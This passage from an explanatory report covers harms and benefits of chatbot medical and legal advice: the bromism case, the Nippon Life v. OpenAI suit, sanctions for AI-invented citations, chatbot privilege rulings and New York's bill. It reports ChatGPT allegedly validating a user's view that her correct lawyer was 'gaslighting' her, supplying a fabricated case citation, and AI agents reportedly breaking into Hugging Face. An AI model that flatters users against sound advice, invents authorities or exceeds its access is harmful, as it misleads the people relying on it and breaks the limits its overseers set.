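Doctors who read AMIE's transcript beforehand found that it helped them prepare in 33 of 44 visits. It is unknown what patients would have done with AMIE's suggestions if they had not been about to see a doctor.

### How the records compare with the experiments

The court records fit the experiments on persuasive wording. Lay readers in the study by Schneiders and colleagues were more willing to act on GPT-4o's legal answers than on lawyers' answers, although nobody had checked whether the answers were legally correct. In lawsuits, judges read the complaints, and the AI-flagged ones did no better despite their extra citations.

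The Chinese patients surveyed by Ding and Wang tended to agree that AI had helped them judge how serious their symptoms were. In their experiment, however, Bean and colleagues scored such judgements against those of doctors and found that chatbots made no detectable difference. The patients may have used better models, but they could report only that they felt better informed, so the experiment is stronger evidence about whether chatbots help people choose the right care.

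People also seem to follow some advice less readily in real use than the experiments imply. In the Korean pension experiment, most participants moved their portfolios towards the AI's recommendation, but on Symptomate, most respondents did not intend to follow advice to see a doctor or go to hospital. Such advice can be harder to follow than advice to change an imaginary portfolio with a few clicks, because an emergency visit can take a night and cost a lot of money.

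Staying at home takes no money or effort, and 85.4% of respondents whom the chatbot told to stay at home planned to do so. If people treat ChatGPT's advice the same way, they are much more likely to follow it when it wrongly reassures them than when it wrongly alarms them.

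## Reports of harm, and who answers for wrong advice

A case report describes what one person asked a chatbot and what happened after they acted on the reply. It can prove that a particular harm is possible and show how it came about, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the people who got a similar answer and were unharmed or better off. Most of these reports are about harm because doctors write up unusual illnesses and courts hear disputes. Companies tend to choose stories in which their own products helped.

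### A salt substitute that caused poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

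A blood test wrongly showed far too much chloride, because bromide can register as chloride on the usual test. After consulting poison control specialists, the doctors suspected bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was well known in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. The man's bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

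As he recovered, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) but found advice only on cutting out sodium. Having studied nutrition at college, he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable two weeks after he left.

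Only the patient is known to have seen ChatGPT's reply. He said he had read there that bromide can replace chloride, and his doctors think the answer was probably about some other use, such as cleaning. They infer from the dates that he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. It is therefore unclear whether ChatGPT recommended bromide as food or answered a chemistry question that never mentioned food.

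Either way, a professional would probably have stopped him. The doctors think a medical expert would have been highly unlikely to mention sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute. The case is weak evidence about current models, whose answers to the same question may differ.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* later noted that the company had also said it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

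### A settled claim that ChatGPT helped to reopen

Graciela Dela Torre's dispute with the insurer Nippon Life is the best-known legal case. Most details are allegations from the complaint Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in federal court in Illinois on 4 March.

Dela Torre received disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow until Nippon decided in 2021 that she was no longer disabled. She sued, then settled in January 2024, giving up all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, meaning she could not bring it again.

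A year later, she told her lawyer that the settlement was based on errors and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied that there were no errors and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was. She then fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to reopen the case.

ChatGPT drafted a motion for Dela Torre under Rule 60(b), which lets a federal court set aside a final judgment for reasons such as fraud or new evidence. One argument was that her own lawyer had pressed her into signing a blank signature page, but the part of the rule cited covers misconduct by the opposing party. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Dela Torre had meanwhile started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and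 in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon counts 44 motions and similar papers in that lawsuit alone.

One of her filings cited a 2013 federal decision called *Carr v. Gateway*, which does not exist. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT gave a summary and the same citation. Bayles (2026), in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, found that the Illinois Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 2011, but on a different kind of claim. This mixture of real and false details is harder for a lay user to catch than a wholly invented case, because a search for the name finds a real one.

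The lawyer's advice was right, and if Nippon's account is accurate, ChatGPT encouraged Dela Torre to reject it. But she wanted to challenge the settlement before she asked ChatGPT anything, and her first question was about her lawyer's manner, not whether the law allowed her to reopen the case. Bayles reports that it is unclear whether Nippon obtained her chat history. Nippon's evidence that ChatGPT wrote the filings includes their style and the scales-of-justice icons in their headings. Dela Torre does not regard herself as ChatGPT's victim, and has defended it in court papers as a tool for people without a lawyer.

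### What Nippon claims and how OpenAI answers

Nippon claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the legal process, and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases was the right person to deal with bad arguments.

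To win its claim about the settlement, Nippon has to show, among other things, that OpenAI knew of the agreement and meant to cause the breach. OpenAI says that a program that predicts words can do neither. Nippon replied that OpenAI, which trained the model, is responsible for its own tool. It also pointed out that OpenAI had described other AI agents as "knowing" facts and acting deliberately when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, objects that OpenAI also praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice, and so wants credit for ChatGPT's legal help without responsibility for it.

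On the licensing claim, Kalish notes that a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law, which exempts people who represent themselves but not those who advise them. Courts have applied such rules to software before. In a Missouri case about LegalZoom, which sold automated legal documents, a federal judge let customers pursue a similar claim and wrote that using a computer program "does not change the essence of the transaction". But LegalZoom's employees reviewed the documents, and no one has alleged that anyone at OpenAI reviewed Dela Torre's.

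The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and a ruling may settle less than either side hopes. A 1917 Illinois law that bars corporations from providing legal services seems to fit the case better, but Nippon sued under an older law written for individuals. If Nippon won, the compensation would also go to an insurer rather than to a user who had received bad advice.

Users have begun to sue on their own behalf. The Florida pastor who says that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a blood clot also alleges that the chatbot often mixed its medical advice with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. His case bears more directly on what a company owes the person who relied on its answer.

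### Fines for invented citations

Courts hold people who represent themselves responsible for the accuracy of what they file, even if a chatbot wrote it. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin, 2026) is a database of court decisions that discuss false material apparently generated by AI. Vaquill AI (2026), a technology vendor, counted 885 US entries involving people without lawyers and 587 involving lawyers as of 12 October 2026. Some entries involve only an allegation of AI use, and many cases ended without a penalty.

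Fines seem to be much rarer. Bloomberg Government found in March 2026 that courts had imposed financial penalties on at least 24 people without lawyers since mid-2023, more than half of them since December 2025. The two counts are seven months apart, so they do not give a reliable rate. No one knows how many false citations judges and opposing lawyers have missed.

Penalties for citing fictitious cases generated by AI vary widely. Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma, cited such cases in a motion accusing his employer's lawyers of misconduct. The employer asked for $7,000 to cover its costs, but the judge fined him $500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). Brownfield had already paid $1,800 for a certificate course on AI hallucination and ethics. A Michigan court ordered Paul Kimmel to pay $2,900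 after warning him to check his citations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025). *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* (Soliman, 2026) mentions a $10,000 fine in Missouri.

The largest award in the database by March was more than $66,000, against a man who sued over the rights to web addresses such as "a.com". He had repeatedly filed fake citations, even after apologising for earlier ones, and the judge described his conduct as bad faith. Charlotin says many of the people fined are habitual litigants, so the largest penalties are a poor guide to what happens to someone who makes one honest mistake.

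New York state judges have not imposed large fines on people without lawyers for AI mistakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). But these people can face other penalties. *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (Mealey's, 2026) describes how three state appeal courts responded to such mistakes. One gave a warning, one ordered the person to pay thousands of dollars in legal fees, and one dismissed the case.

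### Cases in which AI helped

No comparable database records the cases that people won with AI's help, so these counts cannot be compared with a count of benefits. Judges have to write about false citations but have no reason to mention that a chatbot helped someone find a real one.

Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, told a conference that she had seen better pleadings and better-informed responses to motions to dismiss from people without lawyers, but also invented cases. Bloomberg Law lists a $27.5 million verdict against the hospital company Dignity Health among the cases that "plaintiffs or small firms" have won using AI. A law firm may therefore have used the AI in that case, which would mean it assisted lawyers rather than replaced them. Soliman describes a client at a San Francisco legal clinic who used AI to summarise hundreds of pages. The clinic's lawyer could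 then advise him on his next steps in under half an hour.

In medicine, the strongest evidence would be a case in which a chatbot named an illness that a doctor had missed and later tests confirmed it. The case of the Chinese patient with suspected shingles comes close, though the second doctor called shingles only a possibility. In OpenAI's story of the Indonesian mother, ChatGPT corrected her family's own guess. These accounts show that AI can correct human mistakes as well as contribute to them, as it did in the bromide case.

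Both of those patients checked the AI's answer, while the man with bromism followed his plan for three months without any reported check.

### What a user can do after wrong advice

Someone who misses a filing deadline because of a chatbot's advice has much less certain recourse than a client whose lawyer missed it.

| | Licensed professional | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the advice | The professional owes the client a duty of care | Courts have yet to settle what the company owes, and its terms tell users not to rely on the answer alone |
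| Compensation | A negligence claim, usually with insurance behind it | Perhaps a product liability claim, with no professional insurance |
| Complaints | A regulator can suspend or withdraw the licence | There is no licence to withdraw |
| Confidentiality | Law and professional rules protect most conversations | Protection depends on the privacy policy and, in court, on the judge |
| Evidence of what was said | The professional keeps a file | The user may have only the chat log, if they saved it |

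Product liability law makes companies pay for harm that defective products cause. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon's lawsuit is really a product liability case, because OpenAI met the demand for affordable legal help with a system it had not designed to do so safely. This approach avoids the question of whether a chatbot can know or intend anything. But a user would still have to show that the product was defective and that its answer caused the loss. One wrong answer from a system that is usually right may not be enough to show a defect, and it is difficult to show that the answer caused the loss without a record of the conversation.

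Courts are willing to hear some claims about what AI tells people. In July 2026, Google failed to stop a defamation lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). However, the lawsuit is about statements concerning Starbuck, not advice he followed.

OpenAI's terms may protect it against claims by its users. According to Nippon's complaint, the company began on 29 October 2025 to prohibit the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Mark McCreary, a lawyer interviewed by Bayles, expects this to protect OpenAI in future cases. It is less clear how the terms would help against a plaintiff like Nippon, which never agreed to them. The terms also have not stopped ChatGPT from answering professional questions. OpenAI launched a health feature less than three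 months after the change, and in May 2026 it told the court that Dela Torre was entitled to use ChatGPT for her case. Since disclaimers have little effect on how people treat advice, the terms shift the risk to users but do little to reduce it.

### Whether a chatbot conversation stays private

People tell lawyers damaging facts because attorney-client privilege generally keeps those conversations out of court. US judges have disagreed about how far similar protection extends to chatbot users.

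Bradley Heppner, a former company chairman accused of securities fraud, asked Claude to write reports about the investigation into him. Bayles reports that Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that the exchanges were not privileged, because Claude was not Heppner's lawyer and Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed the company to disclose data to others. The separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit did not apply either, because Heppner's lawyers had not known about the reports.

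Magistrate judges in Michigan and Colorado did apply that second protection to people representing themselves. The Michigan judge reasoned that chatbots are "tools, not persons", so typing into one is not like telling a third party. The Colorado judge pointed out that someone without a lawyer has to act as both client and advocate, but barred the plaintiff from uploading confidential information to a chatbot.

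Under these rulings, a person with no lawyer may have more protection than one who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot without telling the lawyer. No national precedent settles the question. Some lawyers now forbid clients to use AI in their cases, partly for this reason.

### Rules on chatbots that give professional advice

The broadest proposal in the US is New York's Senate Bill 7263, which has changed a great deal. The version the New York State Senate printed in April 2025 would have made companies liable if their chatbots gave "any substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed person may give. According to the law firm Dechert, users could have sued for their losses, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful.

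The New York State Senate amended *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) on 26 May 2026. Under the new text, a company must not knowingly let its chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious member of a licensed profession. The professions include medicine, law, psychology and social work, but not financial advice. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI, but doing so does not release them from liability. They are not liable if a user deliberately got around their safeguards. The amendment removed users' right to sue. Instead, the state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

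The amended bill would probably not have helped the man with bromism or anyone else who received a wrong answer from a chatbot that never posed as a professional. It is also not yet law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill went to the Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and had not passed the Senate by early September. A matching bill was awaiting a vote in the Assembly.

Dechert lists similar but narrower laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee. The Nevada and Illinois laws, both from 2025, deal with mental health care rather than professional advice in general.

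### Whether bans protect the public or the professions

Pretending to be a doctor is a crime in New York. Kristen Gonzalez (2026), who sponsors the New York bill, argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that the same standard should apply to a chatbot that invents a medical licence.

Critics objected to the original bill's wider ban on substantive answers, but few defend chatbots that pose as doctors. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, said the ban would stop chatbots from giving basic information and invite frivolous lawsuits, according to *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (Clark, 2026). The association's members have an interest in the outcome, but information is hard to separate from advice in practice. A chatbot that tells a tenant how many days they have to answer an eviction notice is giving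 information, but it can be giving legal advice if it answers whether the tenant's own deadline has passed.

Another objection is that licensing rules protect professionals' incomes as well as the public. Both motives appear in the history of American law. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court justified its licensing rule as protecting clients from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Yet Kalish notes that other states of the period let almost anyone practise. New Hampshire extended the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana to every voter in 1851. Later in the century, corporations began competing with lawyers by doing legal work without them.

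People who cannot get a lawyer would lose the most from a ban. Americans have no general right to a lawyer in civil cases. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, reported in 2022 that low-income people make 1.9 million requests for help a year and that half are turned down for lack of resources. David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Bayles that policymakers should consider that an imperfect tool lets such people defend themselves against a bank or a landlord.

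Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts replies that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice". People in legal aid also say that a good lawyer tells clients when they cannot do what they want, which chatbots often fail to do. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation says that legal aid lawyers do this all day. A New York State Bar Association task force feared that people with little money would have to settle for inferior AI while others kept their lawyers.

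Dela Torre's case supports Souza and Tripp more than it supports a ban. Her lawyer told her no, and the harm began when she preferred a chatbot's answer to his. Someone whom legal aid has turned away has no lawyer's advice to reject. A ban on substantive answers would treat both people the same way, whereas a ban on false credentials would leave both free to ask and remove one bad reason for believing the answer.

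Some courts and charities have tried to help people with legal problems without giving legal advice. The federal court for the Northern District of New York has a chatbot, Pro Se Pal, that explains procedure and helps people prepare papers but may not advise them. It can tell a defendant how to file a response to a lawsuit, but not whether to settle instead. For that, the defendant still needs a lawyer, or will ask a general chatbot whose maker has not accepted responsibility for the answer.
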